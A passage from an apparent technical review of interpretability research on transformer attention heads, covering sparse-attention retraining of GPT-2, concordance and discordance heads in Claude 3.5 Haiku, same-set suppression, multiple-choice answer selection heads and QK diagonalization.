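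The retrained OLMo performed about as well as the original on a range of benchmarks. The short training passages are a bigger concern, because a head that attends across hundreds of tokens cannot do so in a passage of 64. In a preliminary test, the researchers trained a dense and a sparse version of Llama 3.2 1B with a context of 8,192 tokens. The two were almost equally good at finding a fact hidden in a long text (91.8% for dense, 91.9% for sparse). But this task requires retrieving only one item, which should suit sparse attention.

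To compare circuits, the researchers used pairs of prompts differing in a detail that changed the answer. They ranked heads by how much the answer shifted when they replaced a head's activity on one prompt with its activity on the other. Then they counted how many top-ranked heads they had to keep to preserve 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. To copy a string of letters, the original GPT-2 needed 61 of its 144 heads, while the retrained one needed 9. On the names task and three others, the retrained models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges.

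Some of this reduction is automatic, because most edges can't contribute to any circuit once training has closed more than 99% of the gates. The smaller reduction in heads is better evidence that the computation itself became more concentrated, though this reduction varies a good deal from task to task.

### From "large" to "small"

Draye and colleagues then gave both versions of GPT-2 the prompt *The opposite of "large" is "*, whose correct continuation is "small". To draw graphs, they trained cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers. After pruning, the graph for the retrained model had 82 features. Most of them concerned opposition, size, text in quotation marks or the answer.

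Features on the word "large" had direct links to the output "small". In the retrained model, five heads accounted for 80% of the strength of these links, compared with more than forty in the original. All five are in late layers and attend from the final quotation mark to "large". None depends on another's output. Their OV circuits convert the representation of "large" into that of "small" and write it at the last position, where the model makes its prediction.

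The researchers found that these heads attend to "large" because their queries came mainly from features for quoted text, and their keys from features for size and opposition. So the information that an opposite is wanted had apparently reached the word "large" before the five heads attended to it.

This result agrees only partly with the Claude result, though Draye and colleagues describe the two as agreeing. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the "opposite" features acted on the query side. In the retrained GPT-2 they seem to act mostly on the key side, although the paper's appendix also lists features for opposition and size among the strongest influences on the query of head 8.6, one of the five heads. The models differ in size and the prompts are in different languages, so the mechanisms may differ too. The GPT-2 account also rests on attribution alone, without a steering test like the one on Claude.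 Suppressing the opposition features first at "large" and then at the final quotation mark would show which side matters. The feature labels also need checking, since one of the "opposite" features is active on "wider" in phrases like "the wider region".

### Does the retrained model explain the original?

If the original GPT-2 uses more than forty heads to find an opposite, an account of five heads in a retrained copy can't fully describe how the original does it. Draye and colleagues accept this, saying that they don't aim to preserve the original circuit and that they expect differences because the penalty pushes the model to reorganise its computation.

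On the names task and a task about choosing a later year, 40 to 50% of the most important heads were the same in the original and retrained versions of GPT-2. This overlap is hard to interpret without knowing how many heads were compared, since two random sets of 20 heads out of 144 share 14% of their members on average, and two random sets of 60 share 42%. For individual edges, 5 to 10% of those in the retrained model matched the strongest ones in the corresponding original head, compared with 2 to 5% for randomly paired heads. The match is better than chance but low, so most of the retrained model's edges are poor evidence about where the original attends.

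The retrained model could still show which features control attention in the original, if the forty heads all did the same thing, each contributing a little, and retraining concentrated their work in five. But if the forty heads used several different mechanisms and retraining kept only the one best suited to sparse attention, the simple account would be misleading. The researchers have transcoders for both models, so they could compare the features behind the forty heads' scores with those behind the five. They could also ablate the same five heads in the original and see whether this weakens the prediction of "small" more than ablating five other late heads does. Head 8.6 would be especially interesting because it is one of the S-inhibition heads from the names task in the original GPT-2. It may have had both functions all along, or it may have acquired the second during retraining.

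A fair comparison also needs a copy of GPT-2 trained for just as long without the penalty, because further training can itself change a model's internals. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) removed many weights from a trained image model and then trained it further to recover its accuracy. That further training changed several measures of the model's internals as much as removing the weights had. The remaining weights formed more distinct groups, but the circuits for recognising particular classes of image did not shrink. Because sparsity does not always bring simpler circuits, researchers have to check the circuits directly.

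### Models with sparse weights from the start

The same question arises for models trained from scratch to be readable. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, restricted the weights rather than the attention edges. They trained small models on Python code and, after each step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. On 20 simple coding tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss.

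One of these circuits includes a head simple enough to explain completely. It closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In an early layer, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. A head in layer 10 uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value, and its query is constant. It therefore attends to the opening mark and copies its type. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be understood individually, far more than in ordinary models.

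Gao and colleagues estimate that their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and they don't expect the method to reach the most capable systems. Sparse post-training needs much less computation because it starts from a model that already works, but the weights inside the model's heads remain dense.

Gao and colleagues went further in testing whether a readable model explains an ordinary one. In one experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other at every layer. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

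They also used a sparse circuit to predict a mistake. Their model judged how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding tokens, so a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. Their model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Someone could test the opposites circuit in a similar way by writing prompts in which a second quoted adjective competes with "large", using the five-head account to predict which ones would mislead the retrained GPT-2, and checking whether they mislead the original as well.

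## Heads that respond to a match or a mismatch

Some heads compare two things in a text, and where they attend depends on whether the two agree. Kamath and colleagues found heads like this while studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers yes-or-no questions. In the same model, Luger and colleagues found another such head, which attends to the item in a list that does not belong with the others.

### Is a banana yellow?

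Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" to "Answer with yes or no. The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" when "red" replaces "yellow". Kamath and colleagues expected the model to recall the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence that it recalled the colour first.

They traced each answer backwards through the model's features. "Yes" came from "correct answer" features, which came from a feature for plausible properties of things. "No" came from features for false statements about equalities, which came from a feature for discordant statements. The "plausible properties" and "discordant statements" features were each active on only one of the two prompts, yet both got strong inputs from the word "banana". Many of these inputs were general noun features, such as one for nouns that follow a descriptor. These inputs differed slightly between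 the prompts, but not in a way that explained the opposite answers.

The important difference was in which heads carried the information. With "yellow", one group of heads attended from the colour to "banana", and the researchers called them concordance heads. With "red", a different group did, the discordance heads. QK attribution, which splits an attention score among pairs of features, showed that colour features on the query side were interacting with banana features on the key side:

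| Pair of features | Concordance heads | Discordance heads |
|---|---|---|
| "yellow" and "banana" | Raises the score | Lowers the score |
| "red" and "banana" | Lowers the score | Raises the score |

When a concordance head attends to "banana", its OV circuit turns features there into the "plausible properties" feature. A discordance head's OV circuit turns them into the "discordant statements" feature. The resulting feature therefore depends mainly on which heads attend to the noun, and much less on the features at the noun. Kamath and colleagues do not yet know exactly which features at "banana" the OV circuits use.

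The weights show the same contrast without any reference to features. The eigenvalues of W_QK tend to be positive in the concordance heads and negative in the discordance heads. Suppose v is a direction of length 1 that W_QK multiplies by an eigenvalue λ. If the query position contains a units of v and the key position contains c units, this direction adds

(a v)ᵀ W_QK (c v) = λac

to the score. With a = 2 and c = 3, it adds 6 if λ is 1 and subtracts 6 if λ is −1. A head with mostly positive eigenvalues therefore tends to attend to positions that resemble the query position, and a head with mostly negative ones tends to avoid them.

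This check is useful because it doesn't depend on the autoencoder or on anyone's labels, but it doesn't show which resemblance matters. For a resemblance to explain the banana case, the streams at "yellow" and "banana" would have to share some direction, perhaps one for yellow things.

### Turning "Yes" into "No"

Kamath and colleagues tested this account on the prompt about a yellow banana. In the query-side input to the concordance and discordance heads, they raised one "red" feature and lowered one "yellow" feature. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No", even at moderate steering strengths. This is good causal evidence for the account, because they changed only the input to these heads and their attention shifted as predicted. In further tests, scaling the output of a single head was enough to reverse the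 answer, and combining several heads had a stronger effect.

Turning "No" into "Yes" through the concordance heads took stronger steering than turning "Yes" into "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that this is because a statement must meet more conditions to be correct than to be incorrect. Perhaps each concordance head checks a different aspect of the statement and the model says "Yes" only if every check succeeds, while one strong mismatch is enough for "No". They compare this to how a person can tell without multiplying that 24 × 4 is not 1,023,331, because the number is far too large.

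The asymmetry could also have a simpler cause. The model might lean towards "No" on such questions, or the discordance heads might write larger vectors. Supporting the idea of separate checks would require finding concordance heads that respond to different kinds of error, for example one that responds to an answer of the wrong size and another that responds to an odd number where the answer must be even.

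### Checking a sum without adding

The same heads help check arithmetic. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" to "18+5=23?" and "No" to "18+6=23?". In both cases, the heads attend from "23" to the second number in the sum. The concordance heads attend more when the sum is right, and the discordance heads attend more when it is wrong. On the query side, Kamath and colleagues found a feature for numbers that differ by 5, as 18 and 23 do. Its interaction with "5" raised the concordance heads' score and lowered the discordance heads' score, while its interaction with "6" did the opposite.

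Here too, they found no clear evidence that the model first computed the correct total and then compared it with 23. It detected that 18 and 23 belong to a sequence that goes up in fives, so the second number should be 5. Checking the answer therefore didn't require computing the total, though it did require some arithmetic, since finding the gap between 18 and 23 amounts to a subtraction. This method works only for checking, because it uses the 23 already given. Similarly, a model can match yellow to a banana without first retrieving the banana's colour.

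Failing to find a step is weaker evidence than finding one, because the autoencoder may have had no feature for it, so evidence from another method is valuable. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) studied four open models with between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters. The models had to judge whether solutions to short word problems were valid, such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 16 apples". Fewer than 0.1% of the connections between the models' components were enough to reproduce almost all of this behaviour.

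Many of the important connections involved what the researchers call consistency heads, which compare digits in the lower and middle layers. One of them is head 2 of layer 12 in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a model that reads numbers one digit at a time. If the sum gives 13 and the final answer is 16, this head attends strongly from the second "1" to the first, but not from the 6 to the 3. If both numbers are 13, it attends strongly between both pairs of digits. Other heads attend strongly between digits that differ. The two types resemble the concordance and discordance heads in Claude.

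A model that relies on such heads should miss an error that appears twice, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples". Bertolazzi and colleagues tested this with pairs of prompts, one correct and one with a repeated error. Qwen-2.5-1.5B judged both prompts correctly in only about 12% of pairs, and usually called the faulty solution valid. They then took the activations of six consistency heads from a prompt where only the sum was wrong and inserted them into the run with the repeated error, using six randomly chosen heads as a control. The consistency heads' activations substantially improved the model's detection of the error.

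All four models predicted the correct result of the equation every time. But a simple classifier trained on the residual stream could read off the correct result only in the higher layers, after the middle layers had compared the digits. When the researchers added the stream from layer 22 of Qwen-2.5-1.5B to the stream at layer 1, the model detected most of the repeated errors, an improvement of around 81% according to the paper. The model normally computes the result too late to use it for checking. This is strong evidence that computing and checking are separate in these models, at least for adding two single-digit numbers.

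The two sets of heads work somewhat differently, however. The consistency heads compare two numbers in the text, but the total appears only once in "18+5=23?". Claude's heads compare the 5 with an interval that an earlier part of the model has recognised, so they can catch an error that the smaller models' digit comparison would miss. A sum such as 4,817 + 2,956 = 7,773 would be a harder test for Claude, because the model is less likely to have a feature for that interval. It might have to compute the total instead, or check only something simple such as the last digit.

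### The item that does not belong

Luger and colleagues started with a head they found in the middle layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku using HeadVis, their viewer for attention heads. The head's most important words were mostly places, along with some people and teams. The passages where it attended strongly were confusing. In one, it attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although the basketball player Jason Kidd is best known as a Net. So the head was not simply linking teams to their players.

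The researchers then wrote their own sentences, each with one item that belonged and one that did not. The head attended from "Madrid" to Messi rather than to Modrić, who played for Real Madrid. It attended from "Europe" to Zambia, the only listed country outside Europe.

For a systematic test, Luger and colleagues generated 185 sentences that named five cities and claimed that all were in one country, when one was foreign. "Lyon, Paris, Osaka, Nice and Lille are all cities in France" would be an example. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. A head that ignored nationality would do this about 20% of the time. They call the behaviour same-set suppression.

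They also found it in the geometry of the head's query and key vectors. They took queries from short sentences about countries and keys from short sentences about cities, then subtracted the average query and the average key. To see why this helps, write each query as the average q̄ plus a deviation d_q, and each key as the average k̄ plus a deviation d_k. The score is then

q · k = q · k̄ + q̄ · d_k + d_q · d_k

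The term q · k̄ is the same for every city, so it doesn't affect how softmax divides attention among them. The term q̄ · d_k makes some cities receive more attention than others regardless of the country. Only d_q · d_k depends on the combination of country and city, and it has the same sign as the cosine similarity between the two deviations.

The average cosine similarity was −0.47 between a country and its own cities, and +0.01 between a country and cities elsewhere. In the residual stream, before W_Q and W_K, the similarity between a country and its own cities was +0.17, so the head reverses its sign. We would expect this from a W_QK with mostly negative eigenvalues, like those of the discordance heads, so it would be worth checking whether this head's are mostly negative too.

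These cosines can produce a large difference in attention. Suppose the lengths of d_q and d_k multiply to 9, and the cities differ in no other way. Each of the country's own cities then gets about −4.2 from the last term, and the foreign city gets about +0.1. After softmax, the foreign city gets about 75 times as much attention as each of the others, or about 95% of the five cities' total.

The foreign city outscores the country's own cities mainly because the head pushes their scores down. On average, the foreign city's match with the country adds almost nothing to its score. In the banana prompts, by contrast, the mismatch between "red" and "banana" directly raised the discordance heads' score.

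### How a Zambian feature reached the word "a"

Another passage from ordinary text was about a trip to Zambia and mentioned only one other country, Ivory Coast. From "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", the head placed a weight of 0.87 on the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". This looked like noise at first, but QK attribution showed that the largest contribution came from a pair of features, one for Ivory Coast at "Ivory" and one for Zambia at "a".

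Luger and colleagues tested this by replacing "Ivory Coast" with other places:

| Place in the passage | Attention to "a" |
|---|---|
| Ivory Coast (the original) | 0.87 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |
| Lusaka, the capital of Zambia | 0.10 |
| The other 51 African countries | 0.27 (median) |

The drop for Zambia and Lusaka fits same-set suppression well. The median for the other countries is well above both, but it is less than a third of the value for Ivory Coast. So being a country other than Zambia is not enough to produce strong attention. Something else about "Ivory Coast" must contribute, perhaps the way its name splits into tokens.

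Here the country that does not fit is the one attending, whereas in the city sentences the country attended to the item that did not fit. This did not surprise Luger and colleagues, who see the city sentences as a narrow case of a broader behaviour. If they are right, "attends to the odd one out" is too narrow a description, and "avoids what belongs with the current word" may be closer.

The word "a" has no connection with Zambia, so an earlier part of the model must have put the Zambian feature there. The only related word before it was "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. The researchers therefore looked for heads that attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", and found an earlier head whose OV circuit writes exactly the Zambian features that the later head reads. When one head writes to a position and a later head uses that information in its key, researchers call it K-composition.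 The earlier head adds this term to the later head's score:

A_early(a, chikumbuso) · x_Ivoryᵀ W_QK(late) W_OV(early) x_chikumbuso

Induction works the same way. The previous-token head writes information that the induction head then reads in its key. In the names task, the S-inhibition heads write at the position that attends, so researchers call this Q-composition.

K-composition helps explain why the head is hard to interpret from the text alone. The head may attend to a position because of a feature that an earlier head put there, rather than because of the word itself. But Luger and colleagues say they understand this head only partially. Some of the ordinary passages where it attends strongly have nothing to do with places. In others, it attends between places in the same region, with no odd one out.

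Their account also explains where the head attends but not what it writes, so we don't know what the model uses it for. The head could help detect false statements, as the discordance heads do, or it could mark a change of subject. We could test this by ablating the head and seeing whether the model becomes more likely to accept that Osaka is in France.

### When positions compete

The city sentences also show a limit of QK attribution, which explains the score of one query-key pair at a time, while softmax compares the scores of every position. Someone who examines only the features of "France" and "Osaka" might find no interaction that explains why "France" attended to "Osaka", because the main reason is the low scores of the four French cities. Luger and colleagues point out that they have studied only individual pairs so far, so they would miss any logic that depends on competition between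 keys.

The simplest logic of this kind is the rule "attend to A if present, otherwise B". A head can follow it just by giving A a higher score than B. Suppose A scores 8, B scores 4 and each of ten other words scores 0. Their exponentials are about 2,981 for A, 54.6 for B and 1 for each of the others. Now replace A with another word that scores 0:

| Attention weight | With A in the text | After replacing A |
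|---|---|---|
| On A | 0.979 | none |
| On B | 0.018 | 0.832 |
| On all other words together | 0.003 | 0.168 |

B's score is 4 in both texts, and QK attribution splits it into the same pairs of features each time. But B's weight is about 46 times as large in the text without A. B and the query are the same in both texts, so the explanation has to include A's absence.

How strictly a head follows such a rule depends on the gap between the scores. In this example, 55 copies of B would together get slightly more attention than one A, and about 3,000 unrelated words with a score of 0 would get roughly as much as that A. A head could therefore follow the rule reliably on a single page but less reliably in a long document, unless its scores were further apart.

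The concordance heads may follow a similar rule. When the colour does not suit the banana, their attention has to go somewhere else, presumably to an attention sink. The rule would then be "attend to 'banana' if the colour matches, otherwise to the sink". The sink's score would determine how good the match has to be, so examining only "yellow" and "banana" would not reveal that threshold.

It is not yet known how often heads use such rules, but there is some evidence from GPT-2 Small. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the output of every head and described the resulting features with rules. In their illustration, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" promotes "English", but Montreal followed by "speaks" suppresses it. They call the second kind an absence rule, in which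 a distractor, here Montreal, takes the attention that would otherwise go to a word supporting the output.

To find absence rules, Friedman and colleagues took the key feature that most strongly promoted each output feature, and the query feature that attended to it most. They then searched the weights for a distractor, a key feature that the same query feature attended to more strongly and that suppressed the output feature. Most of the features they examined had one, and they report absence rules in over a quarter of features even in the first layer. They also found a few counting rules, in which the output depends on whether one pattern occurs more often than another. Softmax makes these rules possible because each extra copy of a word takes more of the attention.

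These results suggest that competition is common, but they don't measure how much it matters in ordinary text. The search considered only the strongest pair for each feature, and the researchers call it a rough estimate. Only a small share of the passages with the promoting pair also contained the distractor. The output feature was weaker in those passages, as expected, but the distractor can weaken it both by taking attention from other words and by writing against the feature directly. An experimenter could separate these effects by setting the distractor's value vector to zero and leaving its attention score unchanged, so that only the loss of attention remained.

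Some methods provide part of what an account of competition needs. Lee and colleagues divide the score at every position into parts, which lets researchers compare the candidates. They also suggest that the "winner-takes-all" behaviour of softmax allows a small head to fit more features into its query and key vectors than they can hold separately. The overlap adds to the scores of wrong positions, but does little harm as long as the right position scores much higher. Researchers should therefore look most closely at the positions that score nearly as high as the top one.

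ACC++, which Franco and colleagues base on the softmax weights themselves, can also credit a signal for lowering a rival's score. But it analyses one prompt at a time, so on a prompt that contains A, it can show why A won but not that B would have come next.

To find the rest of the rule, someone has to remove A and run the model again. If attention to B then rises, softmax may have shifted A's share of attention to B, or earlier heads may have responded to the change and raised B's score. Comparing B's score in the two runs would show which happened. Repeating this comparison for many heads on ordinary text would show how often models rely on competition alone.

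## The head that picks the answer to a multiple-choice question

In a multiple-choice question, the model's answer depends on which of several positions a head attends to most. One prompt for Claude 3.5 Haiku contains the question "In what year did World War II end?", the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and the start of an answer that stops after an opening bracket. The model continues with "B". Anthropic's first graph of this prompt showed that the model had copied the letter, but not why it had copied B rather than A or C.

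### A mark on the right option

The letter B comes before the year 1945. Because of the mask, the stream at the letter can't contain any information about the year, so the model has to record that the year is correct somewhere later in the text. Kamath and colleagues suspected that the model does this in four steps:

1. One head copies "B" from the letter to "1945".
2. A "correct answer" feature becomes active at "1945".
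3. At the end of the prompt, another head's query matches that feature. The head attends to "1945" and copies the "B" stored there.
4. Later heads use this "B" to attend to the letter itself.

They found that a fairly small group of heads carried "B" to the end of the prompt. QK attribution showed two main contributions to these heads' attention scores. "Correct answer" features on the key side interacted with the constant term on the query side, which is present at every position, and with query-side features for being about to answer a multiple-choice question. The heads therefore tend to attend to correct answers from every position, and do so more strongly when the model has to choose one.

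The second contribution can matter a lot. Suppose the interaction with the constant adds 3 to the score of "1945", the interaction with the "about to answer" feature adds 6, and 100 other positions each score 0. Then "1945" would get about 17% of the head's attention with the constant alone and about 99% with both interactions.

To test the account, Kamath and colleagues changed the "correct answer" features on the key side without changing the text. When they lowered the features on option B's tokens and added them to option A's, the model's answer moved to A. When they added them to option C's instead, it moved to C. The model chose a year that was plainly wrong, which is strong evidence that the heads follow these features.

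The test shows less precisely where the heads read the mark. The tokens that the researchers steered for each option ran from its year to the start of the next option's year, so those for option B included the letter C. *Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) narrows down the location a little for other models. To recover correct answers that a model fails to give, it scores each option by the dot product of a head's query at the end of the prompt and the same head's key at the option's last token, usually a line break. The option with the highest score is taken as the answer. The method relies on heads that did well on a separate set of questions, so it shows that some heads have usable information at that position about which option is correct, but not that all of them do.

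Nobody has explained how the model works out which option to mark. The graph suggests that the "correct answer" features come from features for 1945 as the end of the war and from "end of World War II" features in the question. But the links between the tokens ran through the sparse autoencoder's error terms. Concordance heads may be involved, since "correct answer" features also came just before "Yes" in the graph for the yellow banana. Tracing the links again with a more accurate autoencoder could test whether they are.

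### Other models, and questions that come last

An earlier study, *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), found a different arrangement in Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads. The study used questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering school and professional subjects. Versions of Chinchilla with 1 and 7 billion parameters chose the right letter about as often as chance, while the largest was right 68% of the time.

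In the large model, 32 heads and 13 MLPs accounted for 80% of the total direct push towards the right letter. Among them were "correct letter" heads, which attended from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right option. They could do this because other heads, called content gatherers, had already attended to the text of the right option and moved information about it to the end of the prompt. That information became part of the correct-letter heads' query, which matched something like "the second item in the list".

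Lieberum and colleagues split each query and key into an average and a deviation, and only the product of the two deviations distinguished the right letter from the others. If the correct-letter heads had a fixed query for correct answers, it would have appeared in the term with the average query, but it did not. In Haiku, the constant term does supply part of such a query. The two results may concern different stages, though. The correct-letter heads resemble the fourth step that Kamath and colleagues proposed, while the content gatherers, which attend to an option's text, resemble the third. It would be fairer to compare Haiku's heads with the content gatherers.

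The order of the prompt also affects how a model selects items from a list. Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) studied this in Llama-70B in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*. When the question came after the list, "filter heads" like those in the smaller Llama 3.1-8B waited until the end of the prompt to compare the request with every item. When the question came first, the model relied more on checking each item as it read it and storing a flag on those that matched. Programmers call these strategies lazy and eager evaluation.

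In the Haiku example, the question about the war comes before the options, so the "correct answer" feature looks like an eager flag. If the question came after the options, the stream at "1945" would contain nothing about the war, and the model could not flag the year there. Haiku would then have to find the answer another way, and it would be useful to know whether it used the same heads.

### The same head on ordinary text

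Kamath and colleagues named each head for what it did on the prompt under study, but did not expect that to be its only role. In 2026, Luger and colleagues followed this up by using HeadVis to examine one of the multiple-choice heads, which they call the answer selection head.

None of the passages where the head was most active was a multiple-choice question. This is unsurprising, because such questions are rare in ordinary text and a model is unlikely to have a head that handles nothing else. But the passages gave only a vague idea of what the head was doing, which Luger and colleagues say is typical of heads in the middle layers.

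They next tried principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, so that vectors of many numbers can be plotted in two or three dimensions. They plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs for the pairs of words for which it wrote the largest outputs. If the head performed several unrelated functions, the points might fall into separate clusters, as they did for another head in the same study. For the answer selection head, all three plots showed one continuous cloud.

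This is only weak evidence that the head has a single job. PCA finds the directions in which the vectors vary most, but variation in those directions may have little effect on the attention score. The vectors for separate jobs might also form clusters only in dimensions that the plot leaves out. Luger and colleagues use PCA to suggest hypotheses rather than to test them.

The features were more informative. In every example that Luger and colleagues analysed, the OV circuit copied whatever was stored at the attended word, and only the QK circuit varied. They describe a multiple-choice question, a function that classifies sentiment, and a dialogue between two speakers. In each, a key-side feature marked some content as relevant, and a query-side feature indicated that the model was about to produce content matching that mark. They concluded that the head helps the model repeat earlier content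 by identifying what the model is about to mention.

However, each example used its own features. For instance, the query feature for multiple-choice answers was never active together with the key feature for sentiment. The head could have one broad behaviour, or many narrow ones that happen to share a template.

### Different features, similar keys

Luger and colleagues passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key matrix, W_K, and searched for other features that W_K mapped to nearly the same direction. The closest ones seemed to mark other kinds of relevant content and were not specific to multiple choice. They were almost at right angles to "correct answer" in the residual stream, but the key projection mapped them all to similar directions. The query projection did the same for features on the query side.

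A projection can make two features indistinguishable by discarding the difference between them. Suppose the stream has only two numbers, with "correct answer" as the direction (1, 1) and another mark as (1, −1). Their dot product is 1 − 1 = 0, so they are at right angles. If W_K reads only the first number, both become 1, and the head gets the same key for each.

Closeness alone would not prove much, because the researchers searched ten million features. If key vectors have 128 numbers and the features point in random directions after projection, about a dozen will have a cosine similarity above 0.4 with any given feature. The better evidence is that the nearest features have related meanings, which chance would not produce. Luger and colleagues ran the same search on another head's link between the two tokens of a year and found only features about years. But "relevant content" is a much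 looser category than "years", and someone hoping to find it could probably read it into many feature labels. A blind test would help, in which someone who did not know the hypothesis tried to separate the nearest features from randomly chosen ones.

### One behaviour or many?

The two possibilities predict different attention scores. If every mark ends up in one shared direction v, and every "about to repeat" feature in one direction u, the score is roughly

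score(q, k) = (u · x_q)(v · x_k)

and any of these queries will match any mark. If each kind of query matches only its own kind of mark, the score is closer to

score(q, k) = Σ_i (u_i · x_q)(v_i · x_k)

with one term for multiple choice, another for sentiment, and so on. The closeness of the projected features favours the first formula, as does the constant in Haiku's query, which draws the heads to correct answers whatever the context. The phrase "content matching that mark" suggests the second. Ordinary text can't easily decide between them, because a multiple-choice query and a sentiment mark don't occur together.

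An experimenter could bring them together artificially. Sen Sharma and colleagues did something similar with filter heads. They recorded the queries of a chosen set of heads at the end of a prompt asking for, say, a fruit, and inserted them into a prompt asking for a vehicle from a different list. The heads then attended to the fruit in the new list. The researchers measured how often the model went on to choose the item that fitted the transplanted request:

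| What the request was about | Model followed the transplanted request |
|---|---|
| Type of object | 86% |
| A person's profession | 84% |
| The country of a landmark | 58% |
| A person's nationality | 50% |
| Rhyme | 4% |

The researchers had chosen the heads using only requests about types of object, so the result for professions shows that the heads are fairly general. The heads also transferred well to a version of the task with lettered options. But they failed on rhymes, so they seem to select items by meaning and not by sound. A filter head therefore performs one operation, and its query specifies what to look for.

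The same transplant could test whether the marks for different tasks are interchangeable for the answer selection head. They would be if a query from a multiple-choice question made the head attend to the marked content in a sentiment example. If the head attended to nothing in particular, each query would need its own mark. Even then, the head might have only one behaviour, as a filter head does, provided that one rule covered all the matching pairs.

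### Why nobody can test the description yet

Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has one behaviour, but they are not fully convinced. The handful of examples they have examined fit the same loose pattern, which they have not yet described precisely enough to test. If they could put it precisely into words, they or a language model could check it against every passage and look for exceptions.

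The claim that the head attends to "relevant" content can never be wrong if the only sign of relevance is that the head attends to it. By contrast, the idea that a country's name avoids attending to its own cities was precise enough for Luger and colleagues to test on new sentences. A similar test of the answer selection head would need a list of marks drawn up without looking at the head, a rule for which query matches which mark, and a prediction of where the head does not attend.

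A precise-looking description of a head can fail on new text. Lieberum and colleagues described their correct-letter heads with a short program in which the key was an item's number in the list and the query was the number of the correct item. When they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the directions they had found explained only part of the heads' effect. With the labels 1, 2, 3 and 4, the heads contributed almost nothing, although the model was poor at that version. They concluded that the names in their program were only a first approximation, and expected the differences between the program and the heads to matter for unusual inputs, such as options labelled 1, 2, C and D.

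### Why one behaviour can need many directions

Even if the answer selection head has only one behaviour, the QK circuit for that behaviour may have a high rank. Better tools for separating behaviours would not solve that problem.

Induction is simple to describe only because the same rule applies to every token. Its QK circuit, as Olah describes it in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, has to match each feature X on the query side with "the previous token was X" on the key side. A head that does this for thousands of tokens has to represent thousands of pairs. They can't all have independent directions in a head of dimension 64 or 128, but they may well use every direction available.

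A transcoder feature reads one direction and writes one direction, so researchers can name it from the texts that activate it. A QK circuit of rank one is almost as easy, because its query direction and key direction are fixed apart from their lengths and signs. At higher ranks, there are infinitely many ways to divide the same circuit into pairs. For example, the score

q₁k₁ + q₂k₂

is exactly the same as

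½(q₁ + q₂)(k₁ + k₂) + ½(q₁ − q₂)(k₁ − k₂)

so the weights alone can't show whether q₁ or q₁ + q₂ is the meaningful quantity. Singular value decomposition picks one division, but not necessarily the meaningful one.

### QK diagonalization

Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, describe an attempt to learn meaningful pairs automatically, which they call QK diagonalization. They give multiple choice as a reason for wanting such a method, since the interesting part of the computation is the choice of which answer to attend to. One encoder turns a head's query vector into a set of query-side features, and a second encoder turns its key vector into an equal number of key-side features. Each query-side feature interacts only with the key-side feature of the same number:

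predicted score(q, k) = Σ_i α_i(q) β_i(k)

Here α_i and β_i are the activations of the two features in pair i. Softmax turns the predicted scores into an attention pattern, and training reduces the difference between this pattern and the real one. Further penalties keep most features inactive. With 100 active features on each side, diagonalization leaves at most 100 pairs, instead of the 10,000 in ordinary QK attribution.

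The simplest version uses rank-one pairs, in which α_i and β_i are single numbers. With this version, Jermyn and colleagues had trouble reaching their two targets at once: a normalised error of about 0.25 or less, where 0 is a perfect match, and far fewer active features than the head has dimensions. The second target matters because singular value decomposition already splits a head of dimension 64 into 64 pairs with no error, so an explanation that uses nearly as many at a time is hardly simpler.

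The features that emerged were puzzling because, in almost every variation, about 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the effect, however many features the researchers provided. When they studied one head at a time, most of the other features were never active. When they trained on all the heads of a layer together, many of the extra features were active but cancelled out, because half raised scores and half lowered them by the same amount. Adding features to an ordinary sparse autoencoder usually reduces the error, but here it did not.

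The induction features were often easy to interpret, and more complex than matching identical tokens. Some matched surnames, others syllables in words beginning with C or K, and others words for directions in space. This makes sense because induction consists of many one-to-one matches, only a few of which apply to any one word. Rank-one pairs suit that structure even if the head as a whole has a high rank. The heads' other behavior apparently did not separate as cleanly into such pairs.

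Jermyn and colleagues considered whether their training was at fault or whether a reasonable number of rank-one pairs can't reproduce real attention patterns. They leaned towards the second explanation and turned to high-rank features, in which each encoder produces several numbers per feature and the two sides interact through a dot product. They presented this as early work, so the failure casts doubt on rank-one pairs but doesn't rule them out.

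The pairing rule could also be to blame. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use rank-one pieces without requiring them to match one to one. They split W_Q and W_K themselves into many pieces and train the pieces so that a model needs as few as possible on any input. The model must also keep working when an adversary removes the unneeded pieces in whatever combination does the most damage. Leaving out position, the score becomes

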